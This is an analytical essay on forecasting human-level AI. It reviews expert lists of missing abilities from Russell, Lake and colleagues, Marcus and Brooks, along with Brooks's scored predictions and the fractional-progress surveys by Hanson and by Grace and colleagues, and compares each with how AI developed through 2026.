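AI's recent results in mathematics are the best evidence that it can discover new theory. Bauschard describes a week in November 2026 when an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

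Still, people had posed both problems long before. Russell's LIGO example was about building theories of the physical world. The closest case on Bauschard's list is a proposal about quantum gravity that a Stanford physicist developed over months with GPT-6 Astra. The proposal is too new to count as an established theory.

Cumulative learning also means keeping what one has learned, which is hard for models that stop learning when training ends. If such a model works out a useful concept during a task, it loses that concept afterwards unless it can read notes about it next time or developers include it in a later model's training.

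The main dispute is whether notes are good enough. Russell's account of science supports the use of notes, because he stressed that later scientists had only the written findings of earlier generations, not their original observations. But people also build up skills through practice, and notes convey facts better than skills. In his 2022 essay, Russell defined general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any setting where people can. By that definition, a system that cannot keep its skills from one job to the next still lacks something important.

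### What Russell says now

Russell still thinks AGI is several major breakthroughs away and argues that scaling has hidden the limits of current methods, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 podcast. In Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he says "I've never really bought into this scaling argument" and argues that the returns are diminishing. He nevertheless sees danger in the race between AI companies. In February 2026, Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported his warning that it could risk human extinction.

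Evidence from the rest of 2026 has weakened the claim of diminishing returns, since METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. Russell has a stronger case that scale alone was not enough, because developers also had to find out how to train models to reason at length, largely by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Other prominent researchers expect that more such ideas will be needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the period from 2026 onward another "age of research", after an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

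Most of the new ideas have differed from the kind Russell predicted. In 2022 he thought the field would probably swing back within a decade towards systems built from logic and probability, with deep learning mainly handling raw perception. As of 2026, the strongest systems are large neural networks that use logic-based programs, such as proof checkers, as tools.

Russell's count also stayed at "several" from 2019 to 2026, although AI has achieved most of one item on his list and large parts of two others. Either he does not accept those gains or he now thinks other things are missing. Either way, the count has been a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI.

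## Other lists of the 2010s: cognitive scientists, Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Other researchers besides Russell also tried to list what AI still lacked. Four cognitive scientists looked at how children learn and asked which parts of that process machines lacked. The psychologist Gary Marcus listed the weaknesses of deep learning, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed skills that people have and machines did not.

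Such a list can contain missing abilities, such as tying a shoelace, or missing ideas, which researchers must discover before they can build a machine with those abilities. People can test whether AI has gained an ability. But a forecast that counts breakthroughs needs the number of missing ideas, and a list of abilities, such as Russell's, does not provide that number.

### How children learn

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that most neural networks recognised patterns, while people build models of the world and use them to explain, imagine and plan. They named five main ingredients of human learning:

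- intuitive physics: by two months old, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other;
- intuitive psychology: infants expect other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently;
- compositionality: people build new concepts from familiar parts, and can see a strange vehicle as wheels, a platform and handlebars;
- causality: people work out what process produced the things they see;
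- learning-to-learn: people use what they learned on earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing program, the DQN, played it for about 924 hours and still scored less than 10% as well as a professional gamer who had practised for about two. Later versions came close to the gamer's score but learned slowly. One eventually reached 83% of that score, but it was at 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with 1.5% for random play. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

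People could also switch goals immediately. Someone who knows Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game and the DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but replied that machines needed this prior knowledge. They doubted that more practice on other tasks would be enough. In a test of recognising a new handwritten character from one example, the best neural networks had a 23% error rate after training on five alphabets, compared with 4% for people. A program that Lake's team had built around compositionality and causality did about as well as people.

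The cognitive scientists claimed less than a forecaster might assume. They wrote that their argument had little bearing on AI that does not imitate people, and quoted the observation, from the textbook Russell co-wrote, that the Wright brothers succeeded after they stopped imitating birds. They called their five "hardly the only ingredients" and left open whether engineers would have to build the ingredients in or machines could learn them.

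That last point matters most for a forecast. If a machine can learn intuitive physics from enough data, nobody needs a new idea about it, and the item adds no time to the forecast. Language models have since made the reviewer's objection look stronger. They bring very broad experience from text to a new task, and can often do it after a few examples or a written instruction.

### The limits of deep learning

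Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, went further than Lake's team and argued that deep learning could not reach AGI without other techniques. He gave ten reasons. Deep learning, he wrote:

1. needed huge amounts of data;
2. transferred little of what it learned to new situations;
3. had no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence;
4. struggled to infer anything that a text did not state;
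5. was opaque, even to its developers;
6. made little use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics;
7. could not tell causes from correlations;
8. assumed a world that stays the same;
9. gave answers that people could not fully trust;
10. was hard to engineer with.

Marcus thought many of these came from one problem, that neural networks do well only on cases that resemble their training examples. He had shown this in 1997 with a small experiment. He trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied even numbers correctly, including some they had never seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network would answer 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output was always 0 during training, and the networks learned to leave it at 0.

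A more recent experiment supported the same conclusion. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus accepted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything besides deep learning, so the dispute was about how far it could get with a practical amount of data. He thought common sense was well out of reach, and gave examples of questions that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and whether the carrot or the pin has a hole in it after someone pushes the pin into the carrot. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

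Today's language models answer them easily. They learn by predicting the next word, much as some researchers in Marcus's time were teaching networks to predict the next frame of a video, so that people did not have to label the data. Marcus called the video work useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Language models can also learn a new word from its definition, which was his first example of something deep learning could not do.

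Other items on his list have held up better. Language models still make things up, and developers still cannot fully explain how the models work. Marcus also wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, and today's models do write and run ordinary programs. But it isn't obvious that AI had to overcome all ten limits to reach human level. Marcus was unsure how much opacity matters, and people cannot inspect their own brains either.

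### The skills of small children

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has worked in AI since 1976. In July 2018 he published a four-part essay on the way to superintelligent machines, as noted in Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018). For the third part, Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, picked seven things that AI could hardly do:

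- see as people do;
- handle objects;
- read a book;
- diagnose and repair things;
- relate maps to how people and robots move;
- write or debug a program;
- bond with people.

Robot hands were one example of slow progress. In 1977 Brooks programmed a robot arm at Stanford whose hand was two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. Forty years later his company was selling a robot hand with the same basic design. He was also unimpressed by a robot that had assembled IKEA furniture, because graduate students had spent months preparing it. A useful home robot would have to notice the delivery, open the boxes, find the instructions, understand them and fetch the right tools, all in a house it had never seen.

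As goals for researchers, Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, proposed four levels of skill:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old, who can see one picture of a giraffe and recognise giraffes from then on;
- the language understanding of a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation among several people and tell who is speaking to whom;
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces and use chopsticks;
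- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place.

Brooks had been working towards some of these skills for years. *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, a profile by Spinney from about 2005, gave Brooks's career goals as building machines with the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. He called all four skills crucial for AGI, but thought that achieving them would be only "a small part of the way". He did not mind whether machines got there by copying people.

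### Brooks's dated predictions

Unlike most of the other list-makers, Brooks attached dates to his claims. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he promised to score them every January until 2050. He marked each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. The table gives his main AI and robotics predictions, with his assessments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

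| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Arrived in 2023: large language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic: long-term memory is still missing |
| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
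| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, first products no earlier than 2030 | No lab demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
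| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks says his predictions held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. That is fair for his predictions about robots. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it fails only if something arrives early. If the delivery robot takes until 2090, the prediction will still count as correct. The "by" dates are better tests, but few of them concern AI abilities.

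His verdict on the "next big thing" is also generous. Large language models are deep neural networks, so they are hardly "beyond deep learning", and at the start of 2023 he still thought the winner might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

He was right, though, that the key paper already existed. It introduced the transformer and came out in June 2017, seven months before Marcus's article and a year before Brooks's essays. The transformer would later provide several of the abilities on their lists, and much of the remaining work was to find out what it could do with far more text and computing power.

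### How far the lists agree

The lists overlap a good deal. Russell's, with its emphasis on language and common sense, fits them too.

| Theme | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge of the world | Intuitive physics | Common-sense reasoning | Filling in what a book leaves out |
| Cause and effect | Causal models | Telling causes from correlations | Diagnosing faults by imagining what happened |
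| Understanding people | Intuitive psychology | Following characters' motives in a story | The social understanding of an eight-year-old |
| Learning from few examples | Learning-to-learn | Less hunger for data | Recognising a giraffe after seeing one |
| Combining familiar parts | Compositionality | Hierarchical structure | Common sense that can be recombined |
| Physical skill | – | A robot that builds tents or furniture | The dexterity of a six-year-old |

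The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks because the people who wrote them had read each other. Lake's team and Marcus cited each other's work. Brooks quoted Marcus and Davis on common sense and reprinted a separate list by Marcus of ten mechanisms to build into AI from the start.

Lake's team and Brooks said outright that their lists were incomplete, and Marcus offered his proposals only as possibilities. An incomplete list can still give a forecaster a minimum number of breakthroughs, but only if each item is necessary and requires a separate new idea. Marcus argued most directly that something besides deep learning was necessary. Lake's team made that claim only for machines that think like people. Brooks argued from the job to be done. A robot that cares for elderly people plainly needs good hands, for example, but this shows only that the ability is necessary,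 not how many new ideas it takes.

The number of items also depends on how finely the author divides the problem. Brooks, Lake's team and Marcus described the same field within about two years of each other. A forecaster who counted each item on their lists as one breakthrough, and expected one every four years (roughly the past rate implied by Russell's guess), would predict an average of 16 years for Brooks's four goals, 20 years for the five ingredients of Lake's team, and 40 years for Marcus's ten limits.

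### Programming arrived without the expected idea

Brooks's claim about programming is the best test of whether an ability needs the idea an expert thinks it needs. In 2018 he wrote that AI that could read, debug and write code was "not even in the same galaxy" as the AI of the day. He said that programmers mentally simulate what a program will do, often with spatial models, and take many clues from the names other programmers chose.

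To show how hard it is to work out what code does, Brooks wrote a one-line routine, replaced every meaningful name in it with a single letter and sent it to two colleagues. One experimented with it and guessed that it stepped through a list. The other worked out on paper that it reversed the list. Brooks then explained a short function from a Mac text editor using only its code, and guaranteed that no AI program could do the same. He argued that if one could, every programmer would already be using it.

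Language models can now do this kind of work, including programming jobs that take experts hours, according to the METR results. They learned it from large collections of code and text, and from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their networks may have learned something like the mental simulation Brooks described, but no researcher had to discover how programmers simulate code and build that into a machine. A forecast based on missing ideas would have included time for that discovery.

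In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress" in a "high impact, but narrow use field", and gave much of the credit to companies that constrain language models to control their mistakes. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, its instructions included calls to Apple functions that did not exist.

The reply is partly right, since developers do surround their models with tests and other checks. The claim that programming is narrow is less convincing, because in 2018 Brooks used programming as an example of human intelligence and argued that a superintelligent machine could not improve itself unless it could program. His dated predictions did not mention programming, so this miss never appeared in his yearly scores.

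### Ford's poll

In 2018 Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Marcus, Brooks, Russell, Tenenbaum (one of Lake's co-authors) and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, and five refused to guess. In the survey chapter, which the publisher Packt has put online, Ford reports that many of them pointed to an unknown number of hurdles still ahead, which makes it hard to forecast by counting breakthroughs.

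The other 18 gave dates from 2029 to 2200, and most asked to stay anonymous. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives their average as 2099. The three earliest guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038, so without those and the latest guess, the remaining 14 must have averaged about 2106. Most of the group therefore expected a long wait, and the late average was not due to one extreme answer.

The two of Ford's interviewees who answered publicly gave the earliest and latest dates for AGI. Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware and said 2029, while Brooks considered the skills machines still lacked and said 2200. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. Demis Hassabis, whom Ford also interviewed, now expects AGI at about the date Kurzweil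 gave.

### What the list-makers say now

In January 2026 Brooks complained that language models produce "something that sounds like an answer", whether or not it is true. He had noted in January 2024 that ChatGPT had no memory it could update beyond the text it was processing. Two years later he wrote that a good conversational agent based on a language model would need some form of memory for past events and probably continual learning, meaning continuous updating of the model itself. This follows from his 2018 complaint that AI systems ran only when somebody wanted something from them and had no continuing life of their own.

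Brooks also expects researchers to look for a replacement for today's neural networks. These need so many examples that training a new language model costs billions of dollars, which gives companies a strong reason to find something cheaper. He predicted that by 2036 there would be several promising candidates but no clear winner. His view of robots has barely changed, and he expects their dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036.

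Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 and noted that Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had voiced concerns too. Sutskever's concern is that models generalise much worse than people do, which is close to the complaint about data from Marcus and Lake's team. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from their own experience. LeCun wants machines that learn a model of the world and use it to plan at several levels of detail, much as Russell did.

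Learning from little data has stayed on the list for a decade, while answering common-sense questions and writing programs have dropped off. Continual learning has moved towards the top, partly because today's models are good enough at single tasks for people to notice that they forget. Like most of the earlier items, it is an ability. Brooks thinks it will take a new mechanism, though written notes may be enough.

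## Robin Hanson's survey of progress in AI subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecast human-level AI without naming or counting the missing ideas. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked about 15 experts how much of the distance to human level their subfield had covered in the past twenty years, a share forecasters call fractional progress. Most said 10% or less, which would put human level centuries away at the same pace.

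Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012 he went to a conference on uncertainty in AI, the branch that uses probability theory, and thought about how far the field had come since he had worked in it. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and only 7.9% described a notable event in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

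Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the probability-based parts of AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a large advance. A few other veterans at a conference roughly agreed. For the next five years Hanson asked experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events the same question, and added their answers to the post.

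### The question and its rules

Hanson wanted answers only from people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield. Such people remember where it started and have watched promising methods run into trouble. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he contrasted them with people in the 1960s who thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. He said an experienced researcher looking at AlphaGo can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real problems.

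He also asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Researchers often define new subfields around methods that have started to work, so a survey of the subfields that look important today would show a lot of progress and miss most of the failures. Hanson stated this rule in October 2013, more than a year after the first answers, and he may not have explained it to everyone he had already asked.

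He preferred this question to asking for a date because people reason differently about distant, abstract things. Someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day but doubt that their current relationship will survive next week. Similarly, Hanson argued, researchers say 40 or 50 years when they think about AI in general, but remember the remaining obstacles when they think about problems they have studied for twenty years. He also pointed to a survey in which people put the loss of most jobs about twice as far off as the arrival of computers that can do almost everything, although the job losses should follow soon after.

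Hanson makes a stronger case that forecast dates are unreliable than that percentage estimates of progress are reliable. A veteran of a subfield knows where it started and where it is now, but nobody has seen the end point. The veteran therefore has to guess how much work remains, which is the same guess that makes dates unreliable.

### The answers

The table gives the answers that Hanson recorded. I have added the last column, which assumes that each subfield keeps its past pace.

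| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in twenty years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability-based AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
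| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
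| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

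Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Faltings and Kautz said that computers had already matched people at this task twenty years earlier and had since moved further ahead.

Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, did not give Hanson a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, and that computers had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. He thought AI still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions.

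### From percentages to centuries

If a subfield covered a fraction f of the distance in the past twenty years, then at a constant pace the whole distance takes 20/f years, and 20/f − 20 years remain. An answer of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, and 10% gives 200 − 20 = 180.

*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by AI Impacts, does this calculation for Hanson's answers, then subtracts the years between each answer and 2020. The median is 372 years from 2020, or 2392, the year that a 5% answer given in 2012 produces.

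Hanson originally concluded that AI probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he wrote that half of the subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level. This range equals 20 years divided by survey answers of 10% and 5%, without subtracting the 20 years already gone.

Hanson then argued that human-level AI would probably take even longer, because it needs human-level ability in most subfields, not just half. How much longer depends on what share counts as "most". In the table, 12 of the 15 answers imply 380 years or less, and the other three imply about 2,000 years or more. The wait is therefore 380 years if human-level AI needs four-fifths of these subfields, and more than 1,980 years if it needs nine-tenths.

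AI Impacts used the median subfield instead, and noted that this could make the forecast too late or too early. A few subfields might reach human level early and be enough for an AI that people would call general, or AI might need subfields that did not yet exist.

The formula is also very sensitive to small differences when the percentages are low. An expert who says 5% could probably just as well have said 4% or 8%, since nobody can measure research progress that finely. But 4% gives a forecast of 480 more years, and 8% gives 230.

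### Whether progress was speeding up

The most important assumption in the calculation is that progress continues at a constant pace, and Hanson asked experts about it. By AI Impacts' count, four said progress was getting faster, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down. The other six gave no answer, possibly because Hanson didn't ask them.

An older summary, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, gives a different count of experts who had seen acceleration. Its text mentions only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, but its table marks four. The expert in the text must be Dollar, whose answer dates from 2014. AI Impacts probably wrote the sentence before the other three answered and did not update it.

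The order of the answers is more informative than the totals. All three reports of steady progress date from 2012, and the two reports of a slowdown date from September 2014 and January 2015. After that, all three experts who commented on the pace said it had begun to increase within the previous five years or less. This is about when deep learning began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech. Extrapolating from the average of the past twenty years gives these recent years very little weight.

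Even modest acceleration greatly shortens the forecast. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance to human level in the past twenty years, and its pace doubles every twenty years. It would cover another 10% in the next twenty years, then 20%, then 40%, and reach human level in about 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. If the pace doubled every ten years, it would take about 39.

Researchers' computing power had grown enormously during the period the experts described, which was a good reason to expect progress to accelerate. Constant progress while resources grew rapidly is weak evidence for constant progress over centuries.

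### Who answered

Hanson asked people he happened to meet, some of whom had just heard him speak, so his sample could be biased without anyone noticing. He also did not choose the subfields to cover AI evenly. Three of the 15 answers were about constraints, two about language and two about robots, but none was about game playing, one of AI's clearest successes.

Some answers fit the question badly. Boden had no particular subfield in mind. Meese studied human vision, so his 5% could describe how well machines see or how well scientists understand human vision. Experts on the same subject also disagreed. Cardie's estimate for language was twice Kautz's, a difference of a century in the estimated time left.

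The larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers produced a far shorter forecast than Hanson's, although its most experienced respondents also estimated slow progress. Hanson's forecast may be longer partly because he surveyed a small number of veterans. Veterans have seen more of the difficulties, but their estimates also average over more of the slow early years.

### What happened to the subfields

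Progress has been fastest in language. Cardie's answer implied that AI would reach human level at language around 2093, and Kautz's implied around 2196. Language models now answer the kind of question that Norvig thought was still far off. If they have covered only three-quarters of what Cardie thought remained, that would be 60% of the whole distance in 13 years, more than four times the pace she described.

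Mitchell studied analogies with letter puzzles, such as what ijk should change to if abc changes to abd. Around 2023 an online commenter tried ten of these puzzles on an OpenAI language model, and it got nine right. It missed the one about what z becomes if a becomes ab. The model answered zb, but the commenter thought the intended answer was zy, which runs through the alphabet backwards. The test was small, and the model may have seen some of the puzzles, since similar ones had been in print for decades. Still, Mitchell's answer implied that AI would need until 2392 to match people at analogies. Since 2023 models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, where much of the work is seeing that a method from one area fits another.

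Shanahan's subfield, knowledge representation, shows a weakness in Hanson's second rule. In the early 1990s, its researchers mostly tried to write down facts in a formal language that a program could reason with, a problem McCarthy worked on for much of his career. Language models learn facts from ordinary text instead. By Hanson's rule, the subfield may have progressed only a little since 2012, because its original project is unfinished. But AI now depends much less on that project. The work left on one approach is a poor guide to how long human-level AI will take if researchers can find another approach.

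A student can now ask a language model to explain a topic, set exercises and correct the answers, which is a large part of what computer-assisted training was supposed to do. Hall had estimated under 1% progress in that subfield in twenty years. Husfeldt's subfield is harder to score because his phrase could mean explaining a subject, which models do clearly for many subjects, or explaining how they reached an answer, which they can get wrong.

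Brooks's 2026 assessments suggest that the estimates for robots have held up best, but even for robots a wait of centuries looks doubtful. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he is not the most optimistic forecaster. Folding laundry is a small part of what hands can do, but Dollar's answer implied nearly 2,000 more years of work on grasping.

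Hanson's calculation has the same weakness as the one based on Russell's count. It assumes each subfield moves at its own pace, but large neural networks sped up language, analogy and teaching together, and researchers now use them for robots too.

### Hanson's defence: progress is rarely lumpy

In 2019 Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century. He argued that progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in a few large jumps. His best measure was how often researchers cite each other's papers. In every academic field, including mathematics, the most-cited papers receive only a small part of all citations. He thought innovation elsewhere followed a similar pattern. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain.

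Lumpiness matters because, as with Russell's list, early arrival becomes less likely as the number of missing steps grows, even if the average wait stays the same. With an average wait of 200 years, the chance of getting human-level AI within fifty years is about 22% if it depends on a single discovery and about 0.9% if it depends on five, one after another. If it depends on a hundred small ones, the chance is practically zero, and the wait will probably be within about 10% of the average. Hanson thought AI was much closer to the last case.

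Another reason Hanson expected many small steps is that he believes intelligence consists mostly of a great many specialised tools. He thinks people are misled by academic subjects in which a few elegant ideas explain a lot. Each discovery would be large if intelligence had ten parts, but no single discovery would matter much if it had 100,000. McCarthy's Einsteins and Solomonoff's general theory both imply a number closer to ten.

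AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives Hanson some support. It reports that large jumps ahead of an existing trend are extremely rare across technologies and finds no convincing reason to expect one in AI, though it leaves the question open.

Hanson's date could be wrong even if he is right that AI rarely advances in large leaps. Smooth progress can be exponential, but the formula 20/f − 20 assumes a constant rate. METR's time horizons for AI models, for example, have doubled repeatedly since 2019 without one enormous leap. Hanson came close to this point himself when he recalled an analysis of AlphaGo, which found that its strength was far ahead of the trend over time but in line with the trend relative to computing power. If computing power drives progress, the forecast should not be measured in calendar years.

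Hanson named conditions under which the forecast would fail. He told AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while researchers' problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. He also said that large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind about intelligence. The transformer is a good candidate for such an innovation, because it let one kind of network do jobs that researchers had previously given to separate systems, though much of the improvement came gradually as the networks grew.

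### Hanson's later estimate

Hanson has since given a date well before the one his survey implies. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median estimate for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on that. The piece is undated, but he wrote it when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news.

The year 2150 is more than two centuries before the survey's median of 2392. One likely reason for the gap is that Hanson thought emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. Copying a brain does not require solving the problems of each AI subfield.

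Hanson explained his doubts about language models with a personal story. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about dramatic new AI programs, concluded that machines would soon overtake people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He wrote that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks people underestimate how far AI still has to go because their own minds feel simple to them.

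Few people in the debate still expect such a long wait. Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Today even people who are fairly relaxed about AI's dangers often expect it within five or ten years. Recent forecasts also count against Hanson's preference for people who keep their distance from the excitement. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most.

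Hanson proposed judging how close AI is by how much the economy pays for it. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, whose share he said had been rising very slowly. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once that share was high. AI's income is harder to exaggerate than a demonstration, but it can give a late warning. A share that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year is still below 2% after four years, but passes 50% after nine.

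## The 2016 survey that put Hanson's question to machine learning researchers

In May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and four colleagues put Hanson's question to a much larger group than he had reached. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They offered payment, kept the topic out of the invitation and received 352 replies, or 21%, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

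Each respondent saw a random selection of questions, and 111 of them answered the one about fractional progress. They first named the area of AI they had worked in longest and gave the number of years. Then they considered three points:

- A: where the area was when they started working in it;
- B: where it was now;
- C: where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

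Respondents estimated what percentage of the distance from A to C the area had covered. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in the area.

Hanson had asked everyone about the same twenty years, but the 2016 survey asked respondents about a period as long as their own careers, and the median career was only six years. Respondents also chose their own area, so they could name one that had become popular because it worked, such as deep learning, which is the kind of answer Hanson had tried to rule out.

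### From fractions to dates

In 2020, AI Impacts converted the answers into dates, using nearly the same formula as for Hanson's sample. If an area covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, then T/f − T years remained in 2016, and four fewer in 2020. For someone with six years in the field who answered 13%, the whole distance takes 46 years, which leaves 40 from 2016 and 36 from 2020. AI Impacts dropped four answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know about areas that had not yet reached human level.

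| Respondents | Answers | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Area was machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Area was a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 | 2064 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

The last two counts for the 2016 survey, 69 and 70, add up to more than 107, so either one of them is wrong or AI Impacts put some people in both groups.

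Sixty-seven percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time, compared with 44% of the people in Hanson's sample who commented on the pace. AI Impacts noted that its dates might therefore be too late, but it could not correct them because nobody had asked respondents how much progress had sped up.

The correction could be very large. Suppose the person who answered 13% after six years saw twice as much progress in the last three years as in the first three. At the pace of those last three years, the area would cover the remaining 87% in about 30 years and reach human level in 2046. If the pace went on doubling every three years, it would take only about eight years, until 2024. If progress were instead steady at the six-year average, the same answer would imply 2056.

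### Why experience made such a difference

Hanson suggested by email that AI Impacts check whether veterans gave different answers, and the veterans did. But only eight respondents had spent twenty years in their area, and one of them gave an answer implying more than 1,000 years. The gap between the answers of the 69 people with under ten years and the 38 with more is much better evidence that experience matters.

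The survey probably also had too few experienced people. Grace and colleagues found that respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of those who had not replied. If everyone had replied, the overall median would probably have been later than 2056.

AI Impacts offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Progress may have sped up, so that a veteran's average includes many slow years, or newcomers may overestimate how much recent progress matters.

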